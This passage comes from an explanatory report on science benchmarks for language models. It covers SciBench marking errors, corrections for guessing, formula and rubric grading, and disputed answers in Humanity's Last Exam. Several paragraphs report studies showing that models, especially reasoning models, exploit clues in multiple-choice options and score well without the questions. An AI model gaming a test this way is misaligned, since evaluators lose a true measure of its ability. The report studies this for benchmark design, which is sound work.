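
Another problem is to count the four-letter code words that can be made from the 26 letters of the alphabet. The reference answer is 358,800, or 26 × 25 × 24 × 23, which is correct only if all four letters are different. That condition appears in the textbook's solution but not in the question. The model's answer, 26^4 = 456,976, is correct for the question as it appears in SciBench. The error is in the benchmark, though Wang and colleagues present this as an example of a model's faulty logical reasoning. They describe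 a human check that the typeset text compiled without errors, which couldn't detect a missing condition.

### The original scores

The best average score was 35.80% in the paper's first version and 43.22% in the 2024 version, both for GPT-4 with Python. SciBench's website later listed 48.96%, after Wang and colleagues reran the GPT models in March 2024. These scores are now out of date, but the differences between the books are still informative. The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo, a faster successor to GPT-4, scored without worked examples or tools.

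| Textbook | Problems scored | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Halliday, introductory physics | 73 | 24.7% |
| Engel, thermodynamics | 67 | 26.9% |
| Thornton, classical dynamics | 47 | 21.3% |
| Atkins, *Physical Chemistry* | 107 | 57.0% |
| Atkins, *Quanta, Matter, and Change* | 49 | 26.5% |
| McQuarrie, quantum chemistry | 39 | 41.0% |
| Levine, quantum chemistry | 34 | 35.3% |
| Stewart, calculus | 42 | 52.4% |
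| Hogg, probability and statistics | 75 | 61.3% |
| Boyce, differential equations | 50 | 46.0% |

Pooling the problems by subject gives accuracies of 25% in physics, 45% in chemistry and 54% in mathematics. The scores on the three physics books are too close to rank, since the standard errors are five or six points, but the gap between physics and the other two subjects is much too large to be noise. GPT-4-Turbo did about as badly on Halliday's first-year physics as on the more advanced classical dynamics, so course level was a poor guide to difficulty.

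Other models did much worse under the same conditions. Claude 2 averaged 14.9%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 9.6% and LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, 2.4%. The best result on the problems with figures was 13.8%.

The effect of a prompting method varied from one book to another. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on McQuarrie's quantum chemistry book from 28% to 44%, but lowered its score on *Physical Chemistry* from 46% to 28%. In the first version, letting GPT-4 use Python raised its average by 7.45 points, while having it write in the Wolfram Language, a language for mathematical computing, lowered it by 12.79 points. Many of the Wolfram programs failed to run because the models kept using single letters that the language reserves, such as E, and underscores in variable names, which it forbids.

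### The examination questions

Wang and colleagues also collected 103 questions from seven university examinations (the counts for each examination add up to 104). They kept the questions private because models were less likely to have seen them in training. Two of the examinations are in data mining, two in machine learning and three in differential equations, so none is in physics, chemistry or biology. Some questions are multiple choice or true-or-false, and the marks are points out of each examination's total.

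The paper gives two averages for GPT-4 on these examinations, 51.57% and 57.54%. The scores for individual examinations show which is right. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's average over all seven is

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{58}{90}+\frac{32}{75}+\frac{40}{56}+\frac{35}{75}+\frac{50}{100}+\frac{70}{100}+\frac{15}{95}\right)\approx 51.57\%$$

GPT-4's average without the last examination, the differential equations final, where it got 15 points out of 95, is 57.53%. This matches the 57.54% figure apart from rounding, so that figure seems to be an average over six examinations. The one to quote is 51.57%, the average over all seven. GPT-4 got 300 of 591 points in total with step-by-step prompting and 297 without it, so the prompting made almost no difference here.

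### Sorting the mistakes into ten skills

To find out why models failed, Wang and colleagues hired two college students to go through GPT-3.5's wrong solutions to problems that had worked solutions, and to mark the line where each went wrong. From 112 of these annotations, they drew up a list of ten skills that a solver needs:

- breaking a problem into parts
- identifying assumptions
- spatial perception
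- causal reasoning
- deducing a solution from the given information
- abstract reasoning
- scientific literacy
- converting a solution into code
- logical reasoning
- calculation

GPT-3.5 then assigned each wrong answer to the one skill it seemed to lack.

Calculation errors accounted for 24.1% of cases when GPT-3.5 answered directly and 7.1% when it reasoned step by step. Causal reasoning errors changed little, from 17.0% to 15.2%, and errors in breaking the problem down rose slightly, from 13.4% to 15.2%. Errors in converting a solution into code accounted for 41.1% of cases with the Wolfram Language and 0.9% with step-by-step prompting and worked examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that no prompting method improved every skill, and that some improved one skill at the expense of another.

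Only the large changes are believable, because GPT-3.5 wasn't a reliable judge. When two people checked 151 of its classifications, they agreed with 123, or 81%. That figure may overstate its accuracy, since some of the paper's examples have clearly wrong explanations.

In one, the model had to find the de Broglie wavelength of an electron moving at 1% of the speed of light. It used the relativistic formula for momentum and got 8.09 picometers instead of 243. GPT-3.5 attributed the error to the relativistic formula and classified it as one of causal reasoning. But the relativistic correction at that speed is only 0.005%. The model had made a calculation error that gave a momentum 30 times too large. In another, the model had to find the weight of the air in a room, with no temperature given. It assumed 20 °C and used the ideal gas law, which GPT-3.5 said didn't apply. Done correctly, that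 method gives 417 newtons, within 1% of the reference answer of 418, so the model's mistake was again in the arithmetic.

Errors like these matter for the paper's conclusions, because Wang and colleagues use the electron example to show that step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to the wrong formula. But the model made an arithmetic error that step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

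| Year | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3-mini | Low reasoning effort | 46.0% |
| 2025 | o3-mini | High reasoning effort | 66.3% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | High reasoning effort | 67.1% |
| 2025 | o4-mini | High reasoning effort | 69.7% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | High reasoning effort | 70.2% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | High reasoning effort | 72.0% |
| 2025 | o3 | High reasoning effort | 72.1% |
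| 2026 | GPT-5.2 | No worked examples | 75.2% |

The 2025 scores come from *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025). Changing the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers, changed o3-mini's score by 20 points and the others' by less than five. Each score has a standard error of almost two points, so the top four models are too close to rank.

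*Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 437 of 580 SciBench problems correctly, or about 75%. This is surprisingly low for undergraduate textbook problems, since the same model scored 91.7% on the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond. Some of the gap is due to the format, because GPQA's multiple-choice options let a model guess or check its answer. Some of it probably comes from SciBench's marking and the problems themselves.

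Zhang and colleagues had graduate students in physics and applied mathematics sort GPT-5.2's wrong answers by cause. The students attributed 52.9% to reasoning errors, 35.7% to a mismatch of scale, 10.0% to imprecision (answers off by 5% to 20%) and 1.4% to a wrong sign. A mismatch of scale means that the answer was more than 100 times too large or too small, such as 2.6 × 10^−10 against a reference answer of 2.6. Zhang and colleagues interpret these mismatches as a failure to handle units and exponents. But the same mismatch would occur if a model wrote out the full answer and the program compared it with a reference answer whose power of ten was in the unit. If this explained every mismatch of scale, about 51 more answers would be correct and GPT-5.2 would score about 84%. Its true score is probably somewhere between the reported one and 84%.

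The 52.9% includes cases where the program failed to extract the answer from the reply, so it isn't a clean measure of bad reasoning either. Half of the problems GPT-5.2 missed only required applying a formula directly. A model that strong should seldom fail at that, which is another reason to suspect the marking or the reference answers.

Zhang and colleagues chose problems suited to simulation in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, and removed those with wrong reference answers or incomplete statements, leaving 107. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on these without tools, at 56%, and GPT-5.2 scored 45%. GPT-5.2 got 75% of the mathematics right but only 26% of the physics and none of the eight problems from *Physical Chemistry*, a book on which GPT-4-Turbo had scored 57% two years earlier. Eight problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but this result looks more like a mismatch between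 the answers and the marking than a gap in the model's knowledge of chemistry. Letting the models use Python raised some scores and lowered others, with GPT-5.2 rising to 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 falling to 45%.

Researchers now use SciBench mostly to test training methods for smaller models, alongside several other benchmarks, and their marking rules vary. *MegaScience* (2025), which introduced a collection of science questions for training, requires both the number and its unit to match, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied the unit. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026), on training a model with several expert models as teachers, uses the 580 problems as one of seven tests. Its researchers ran every model themselves because the same model's scores had differed by several points between public testing programs.

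Some studies use only part of SciBench. *USA*, a study of training AI agents, tests scientific ability on GPQA Diamond and on 105 SciBench problems from Atkins's *Physical Chemistry*. Its method raises scores by a little over four points on average across mathematics, science and code. A score near 50% on 105 problems has a standard error of almost five points, so a four-point gain on the Atkins problems alone could easily be chance.

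## How does the form of the answer change what is measured?

The form of the answer probably explains part of the gap between GPT-5.2's scores on SciBench and GPQA Diamond. Science benchmarks use five main forms, and each gives the solver some information about the answer and allows different marking errors.

| Form of answer | What a solver can gain without the science | What the grader can get wrong |
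|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% by blind guessing, more by ruling options out | Missing a correct choice that the model gave in an unexpected format |
| Ten options | 10% by blind guessing, more if the right option looks different from the others | The same |
| A single number | A remembered answer, or a wrong method that lands within the tolerance | Units, powers of ten and rounding |
| A formula or program | Partial credit for an expression that has roughly the right form | Rejecting an equivalent expression or a different sign convention |
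| A long answer marked by rubric | Points for general statements about the topic | Deciding whether an explanation is complete, partial or wrong |

A guessed number is very unlikely to be right, but a correct number is still weak evidence that the solver used the right method. SciBench accepts answers within 5% of the reference value, so a solver who ignores relativity will be marked correct on an electron's wavelength at any speed up to about 30% of the speed of light.

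### Correcting a score for guesses

Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. The expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k, and rearranging gives the share the solver knows:

$$p = \frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Correcting for guessing on GPQA's four-option questions lowers GPT-4's 2023 score from 39% to (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 19%. With ten options, the same 39% would become (0.39 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 32%. The correction matters little near the top of the scale, where Gemini 4's 96.4% on GPQA Diamond becomes 95.2%. It also increases the standard error, since dividing by 0.75 turns 3 points into 4.

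The formula that corrects for guessing assumes that a solver either knows the answer or has no idea. A solver who never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will average 50%, which the formula turns into 33%. The formula can also give negative scores to models that can't follow the answer format. The 15% that Epoch AI recorded for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 becomes −13%.

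### What the options give away

Giving a question more answer options should make a correct guess less likely. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options. SuperGPQA, a larger set modeled on GPQA and made with the help of language models, also has ten.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how much the options reveal by themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, 41% on MMLU-Pro and 34% on SuperGPQA, or 19%, 34% and 27% after the correction for guessing. By this measure, the options in MMLU-Pro, which has ten per question, reveal more than those in its four-option parent, MMLU.

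Some multiple-choice questions contain obvious clues to the correct option. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, and the correct option is much longer than the other nine. Another asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, and "0" is the only option without a unit.

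The options for the entropy question also leak information in a less obvious way. The natural mistake is to count only the gas, which gives 2.9 J/K. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made this mistake when it had no options. None of the ten options is 2.9 J/K, so a solver that makes the mistake can tell its answer is wrong and try again. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer replies when they have options, because they often solve the problem first, fail to find their answer and start over.

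Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found a different pattern when they showed models only the options, without special training. MMLU-Pro was harder for most non-reasoning models to exploit than MMLU, with corrected scores of 5% to 10%. The two results are compatible because Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options before Chandak and colleagues trained it. The options contain clues, but a model has to learn to use them. A developer who trains a model on many questions of this type may teach it to use these clues by accident.

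Reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than other models, on average across the benchmarks, when they answered from the options alone. Raman and colleagues then added a "none of the above" option to every question and made it the correct answer in about a quarter of them. The lead shrank to 5.3 points. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, and in their written reasoning they often treated the exercise as a trick question.

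### Taking the options away

Many multiple-choice science questions don't make sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had two team members rate whether each GPQA Diamond question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Of the 198 questions, 126 passed, as did 493 of the 800 they sampled from MMLU-Pro. They then compared how 17 models did on these questions with and without the options.

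GPQA Diamond scores fell by over 20% when the answer options were removed, and the best model, from 2025, got 60%. If that means a drop of 20 percentage points, blind guessing explains only about half of it. A model that can work out 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 70%, so the other 10 points or so would come from elimination and other uses of the options. The ranking also changed, with Llama 4 Scout falling a long way and GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up.

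Raman and colleagues ran a larger experiment that was less focused on science. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro but also school mathematics, programming and economics. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without. With four options, guessing adds at most 12.5 points for a model that can work out half the answers, so it would explain less than half of a gap that size.

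Some of the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores probably comes from the grader. Raman and colleagues marked free-response answers with a program that rounded the reference answer to as many significant figures as the model gave, then required an exact match. For SciBench's black-body problem, where the reference answer is 2.10, that rule would reject the more precise 2.08. This strictness makes free-response scores too low, so the answer options seem to help more than they do. I trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

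When a model had to finish its reasoning before it saw the options, and then chose a letter immediately, its multiple-choice score predicted its free-response score well. Reasoning with the options in view inflated the multiple-choice score.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar drop in medicine. Twelve models scored 31.3 points lower on average when they answered 2,576 medical questions without answer options, and the drop was significant for every model. Models trained on medical text relied more on the options than general models did.

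Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found a way to keep exact marking while removing most of the help. They group several questions on one topic, pool all their options into a single list and have the model match each question to its answer. For five GPQA questions the list has 20 options. The chance of guessing all five falls from about 1 in 1,000 to

$$\frac{(20-5)!}{20!} \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

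or about 1 in 2 million. A model that recognizes the right answer should lose nothing, so Eltahir and colleagues treat any loss as credit that the original format gave for elimination.

| Model | GPQA, own options | GPQA, pooled | MMLU-Pro, own options | MMLU-Pro, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.1% | 37.6% | 72.5% | 51.8% |
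| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.9% | 42.4% | 31.2% |

Differences of up to 3 points could come from how the questions were grouped by chance, so Gemini 3.8 Flash had no measurable loss on MMLU-Pro, but it lost 7.5 points on GPQA. The largest GPQA losses were among models with mid-range scores, which know enough to rule out some options but not enough to recognize the answer. Gemma 3 12B was already near the guessing level, so its score had little room to fall.

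A longer list might be harder to handle for reasons unrelated to elimination. To check, Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated questions, keeping the list the same length. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, every text model scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. All the models answered with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so the best current models could have smaller losses at full effort.

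The same method tests whether a model rejects every option when none is correct. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct option from some GPQA questions and allowed "none" as a reply, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the remaining options for 38% of those questions.

### Marking a formula

A question that asks for a formula gives the solver no options to choose from, but the answer is harder to mark than a number. Graders usually check symbolic equivalence with a program such as SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which simplifies the model's expression and the reference answer and checks whether they are the same. This works when the program can read both expressions and simplify them to the same form.

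Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, wanted to give credit for answers that were nearly right. Each PHYBench answer is a single formula, and their program turns it into a tree, with the operations as branching points and the symbols and numbers at the ends. The expression edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the reference tree into the model's tree. Dividing it by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives r, and the score is

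$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & r = 0 \\ 60 - 100r & 0 < r < 0.6 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Inserting or deleting a whole branch of more than five nodes costs only 60% of the usual amount.

In one PHYBench problem, the reference answer for the tension in a string is 2mg + 4mv₀²/l. If the program stores it as written, the tree has 14 nodes. A model that writes 2 instead of 4 in the second term has changed one node, so r is 1/14 and the score is about 53. A model that writes −4 gets the same score, although in its formula the tension decreases as the ball moves faster. The score measures how similar the two formulas look, which is only loosely related to how good the physics is.

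A solver can also earn points with almost no physics. The period of a pendulum must be in seconds, and the only way to get seconds from its length l and the gravitational acceleration g is √(l/g). The correct formula is 2π√(l/g). A solver who guessed √(l/g) from the units would earn between 30 and 40 points, depending on how the program stores the square root.

In return, Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 questions marked this way distinguish models about as well as 1,500 marked right or wrong. The models ranked in nearly the same order under both methods. In April 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 49.5 on this score and got 36.9% of the formulas exactly right, while physics students at Peking University averaged 70.4 and got 61.9% exactly right.

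Scores are unreliable when the program fails to recognize equivalent forms of an answer. A correct answer can then receive zero, as the rope tension P/(3√6) did, or only partial credit. Ansari and colleagues used only the all-or-nothing score in their audit because partial credit can hide a wrongly rejected answer.

Automatic marking has the same problem on benchmarks other than PHYBench. Ansari and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Huang and colleagues found that widely used checkers reject many mathematical answers that are equivalent to the correct one, and Yosef and colleagues found errors in how symbolic graders represent numbers and handle units. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues instead trained a model, SCI-Verifier, to judge whether two scientific answers are equivalent. Ansari and colleagues say that such trained checkers are better at recognizing equivalence but still make mistakes.

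Some benchmarks have the model write a program so that the grader doesn't need to compare expressions algebraically. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Python functions among the answer types for the current version of CritPt, along with symbolic expressions and numbers. A grader can run a function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs. For example, P/(3√6) and √6P/18 both give 0.136 when P = 1. The comparison still fails if the question leaves a sign or a unit ambiguous.

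### Marking the steps

Scoring only the final answer doesn't measure how well the solver reasoned, and a long derivation with one slip at the end gets the same zero as nonsense. PRISM-Physics, a set of 1,401 problems, also scores the derivation. Its process score uses a causal directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each step to the steps that depend on it and never loop back. A graph suits physics better than a numbered list because it doesn't impose an order on independent steps. For example, a solver may write down energy conservation before or after the geometry.

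*PhysElite* (2026), an olympiad-level physics benchmark, marks the answer and the process separately. The grader breaks the model's solution into key steps. Each step earns 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the step has a local slip or a missing condition, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. The solution does not have to match the reference solution, because many physics problems have several valid routes. This is fairer to unusual solutions, but the grader then has to judge steps that have no counterpart in the reference.

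*PRIME* (2026) tests whether graders can judge the reasoning in a solution as well as the final answer. Specialists labeled solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology twice, once for whether the final answer was right and once for whether the reasoning was also sound. The benchmark scores graders on the second label, so a grader that accepts every solution with a correct final answer will lose marks on those with unsound reasoning.

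### Using a model as the grader

A language model can mark an answer by comparing it with a reference answer or by judging its correctness without one. The two methods differ greatly in reliability.

Chandak and colleagues measured it with Scott's π, which has the same structure as the correction for guessing. It takes the share of cases on which two graders agree, P_o, and removes the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

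$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If two graders each accept 70% of answers, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 90%, Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76.

On MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check, DeepSeek-V3's grading agreed with the program's at a π of 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it didn't. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller, reached 0.97 with the reference answer. Multiple-choice and free-response results on the same problems agreed at a π of only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer.

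There was no such program for GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so two of the researchers marked the replies by hand, allowing numerical errors of up to 1%. Recent models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human marker about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other. When leading models marked replies without the reference answer, over 80% of their marking errors were wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

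The human markers compared replies with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators, and weren't specialists in every subject. The experiment therefore shows that models can judge whether a reply matches the reference answer, but this doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test replies designed to fool the grader, for example by offering several answers at once.

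The choice of grading model matters more when answers are less definite. Chandak and colleagues found no significant changes in ranking when they swapped graders. But *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that switching graders changed scores for the same replies by up to 14.7 rating points. A short scientific answer leaves less room for interpretation than a description of a video, though a long explanation in chemistry or biology may be closer to the video description.

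Marking faults also take more work to find than faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that a reviewer can spot a faulty question from the question and its reference answer, but has to read the models' replies to spot faulty marking.

### Ten points and a pass mark of seven

Some research questions have no short answer to check a reply against. For the research half of FrontierScience (OpenAI, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks*, 2025), specialists wrote a rubric for each question. Each rubric has several independent items, worth 10 points in total, that cover intermediate reasoning as well as the conclusion. GPT-5 grades each reply against the rubric, and a reply counts as correct if it earns at least 7 points.

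OpenAI's sample question is about altering the nitrogen atoms that link the units of a phthalocyanine, a large ring-shaped dye molecule. The six visible rubric items are worth 1 point each. The sample reply got full marks for explaining why traditional synthesis gives little control over those positions. It got half marks on three items, including one on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, where it identified basic patterns but didn't clearly connect them to the electronic structure. It got no marks for the synthetic method or the reactivity of the altered ring. Its total was 2.5 out of 6, so even full marks on the remaining four points would have brought it to 6.5, a failing score.

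A solver can earn half marks from general knowledge, so a fluent reply that mentions the right kinds of measurement can pick up several points. The pass mark of 7 keeps most such replies from counting as correct, but it also loses information, since replies with 6.5 points and with none both count as failures.

OpenAI calls rubrics with several components "less objective" than checking a final answer. To check a number, a grader only has to decide whether two numbers agree. In the sample, the grader has to make several judgments per question, such as whether a reply "correctly explains" a spectrum or merely "identifies basic NMR patterns". A reply worth exactly 7 points fails if GPT-5 marks a single item half a point too low. OpenAI would prefer human specialists as graders but says that this doesn't scale, so it designed the rubrics for a model to check.

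## How did later expert-written benchmarks set difficulty and widen the subjects?

By 2025 the best models were getting few GPQA questions wrong, and neither GPQA nor SciBench covered more than a few subjects. Three later projects tried to fix one or both problems: Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025), SuperGPQA (February 2025) and OpenAI's FrontierScience (December 2025). These projects could use four kinds of evidence that a question is hard.

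| Evidence of difficulty | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Course level | The education that the question presupposes | An advanced question may need only one remembered fact |
| Author's judgement | The writer's experience of the field | Writers misjudge what other people, and models, find hard |
| Human baseline | The scores of a stated group of people | Specialists are expensive, and narrow topics have few of them |
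| Adversarial filtering | The failure of current models | Faulty questions defeat models too |

GPQA relied mainly on human answers to set difficulty. SuperGPQA starts from course level and adjusts the set using models' results, Humanity's Last Exam depends mostly on adversarial filtering, and FrontierScience combines its writers' judgement with a filter. Neither Humanity's Last Exam nor FrontierScience has a human baseline, so a model's score of 25% on either can't be compared with a specialist's.

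### SuperGPQA and its 285 disciplines

M-A-P, an open research community, created *SuperGPQA* (2025) with ByteDance's Seed team and 2077.AI. It has 26,529 multiple-choice questions with an average of 9.67 options each. They cover 285 narrow subjects, grouped into 13 broad disciplines, with at least 50 questions per subject. The makers wanted to include fields that other benchmarks ignore, such as agriculture and light industry.

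Coverage is still uneven. Science has 9,838 questions (37%), engineering 7,892 (30%) and medicine 2,755 (10%), while sociology has 143. Specialist benchmarks and models are similarly uneven. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 28 disciplines and scored each from 0 to 3 by how many specialist benchmarks and models it has. The physical sciences and engineering averaged 2.32, the life sciences 2.11, and the social sciences and humanities 1.6.

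Most SuperGPQA questions derive from textbooks. Specialists who held or were pursuing doctorates chose the sources. They preferred worked examples from textbooks, followed by calculation problems with solutions from websites. Students at leading Chinese universities turned these into multiple-choice questions, translating where necessary and adding wrong options. Programs and models then screened the questions, and specialists with web access reworked the suspicious ones, spending over half an hour on each.

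At first, the makers also let the students find the sources. Specialists judged many of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, which wasted much of the early budget. Using exercise websites also wasted money, because some of their "verified" answers were wrong. GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini Flash often reproduced these wrong answers and the faulty reasoning behind them, which suggests the pages were in their training data.

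The best score in February 2025 was 61.82%, from DeepSeek-R1. The makers sorted the questions into easy, middle and hard, using both human judgement and models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model, scored 45%, 38% and 20% on the three groups. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64%, 64% and 57%, so the easy and middle questions were about equally hard for the stronger model. Scores for a single narrow subject are imprecise. With 50 questions and a score near 60%, the standard error is about 7 points.

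### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited specialists with a $500,000 prize fund. They paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to everyone whose question they accepted.

The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports that 41% of the 2,500 questions are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, 10% in computer science, 9% in physics and 7% in chemistry. Engineering, the humanities and other subjects make up the rest. The three natural sciences have about 675 questions, more than three times as many as GPQA Diamond, but mathematics still counts for more of the overall score than all three together.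 About 14% of the questions include an image.

The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before any reviewer saw it, and added o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A free-response question passed only if every model answered it incorrectly. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to about 6,000, from which the organizers chose a public set and a private set for detecting models that had overfitted to the public questions.

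At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, o1 8.0% and DeepSeek-R1 8.5%. These scores don't show that DeepSeek-R1 was as good as o1, because the filter had removed questions that o1 could answer but had not been run with DeepSeek-R1. By the time of the *Nature* version, GPT-5 had reached 25.3%.

### How adversarial filtering collects faulty questions

The filter only detects whether the models disagree with the contributor. They may disagree because the science is difficult, but also because the fact is obscure, the wording is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong.

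Often the easiest way for a contributor to make a question difficult is to ask for a detail that few texts mention. This is much quicker than writing a problem that needs a long and original derivation, and the model fails because it never learned the detail. One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The question is legitimate, since the rules explicitly allow highly specific knowledge, but a wrong answer reveals little about a model's ability to reason in biology.

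Ambiguity is more damaging. A good model answers the box question correctly when it is clearly worded, which eliminates the question. But if the contributor forgets to write "right-hand", every model may answer 0.513 instead of 0.128, and the question survives because of that mistake.

Wrong reference answers are the worst case, since the filter almost never removes them unless a model makes the same mistake as the contributor. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the reference answer was "less than 1" because of small numerical differences between computing methods. A model that gave the textbook result would have been marked wrong,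 which helped the question pass the filter.

A little arithmetic shows how quickly such errors build up. Let w be the share of submissions with a wrong reference answer, all of which survive, and h the share of sound submissions that defeat every model. The share of wrong answers among the survivors is

$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)h}$$

About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the filter. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, about 16% of the correctly keyed attempts would also have to pass to produce that total. Wrong keys would then make up 16% of the questions that passed. The real process was more complicated because contributors could rework a question and try again, but a high error rate after filtering doesn't require careless contributors.

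The problem also grows as models improve. If stronger models reduced h to 5%, the same 3% of submissions that are bad would make up 38% of the questions that pass the filter. A benchmark that filters against the best available models therefore needs more human checking than one that filters against weak models.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After release, they ran a bug bounty, had students solve a sample of questions, and removed questions that models could answer with a simple web search.

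*SuperGPQA* interpreted the same evidence in the opposite way. When several leading models chose the same wrong option, it treated the question as highly suspicious and sent it to a specialist. Sometimes the models had memorized the same bad solution from a website. As with the questions that Land and Bikel flagged in GPQA Diamond, the models' answers alone can't settle whether the models or the answer key is right.

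### The disputed chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, published a check of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used independent specialists and Crow, an AI agent that searches and summarizes scientific papers. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

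The FutureHouse researchers described the contradicted answers as "likely wrong", and the hedge is necessary because published papers contradict one another and an agent can misread them or miss the relevant one. The method also disadvantages answers based on unpublished work, which the rules of Humanity's Last Exam allow.

Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. Before release, they had audited 200 questions in each of two rounds and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. They then ran a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several reviewers checked each question and its author could respond. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's conditions. In several cases, one reviewer had found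 a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

Their case for using several reviewers is convincing, and the extra reviewers probably explain much of the gap between 18% and 30%. Their other two arguments are weaker. They say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Both may be true, but the benchmark's answers are supposed to be unambiguous and easy to verify.

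Even by the makers' own figure of 18% wrong answers, someone who answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score about 82% on those subjects. Phan and colleagues announced a second version, HLE-Rolling, which they plan to correct and extend over time.

### HLE-Verified and HLE-Diamond

Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the reference answer and the worked solution separately. Several strong models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Questions that looked faulty but repairable went to two independent teams, who corrected them without changing what they were meant to test. The result has three parts:

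- **Verified:** 668 questions that the team left unchanged.
- **Revised:** 1,143 questions that the team corrected and checked again.
- **Uncertain:** 689 questions that the team could not settle, often for lack of the right specialist.

More than 668 of the questions were sound, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions without images. Its last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or reference answer changed.

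| Model | Original set | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
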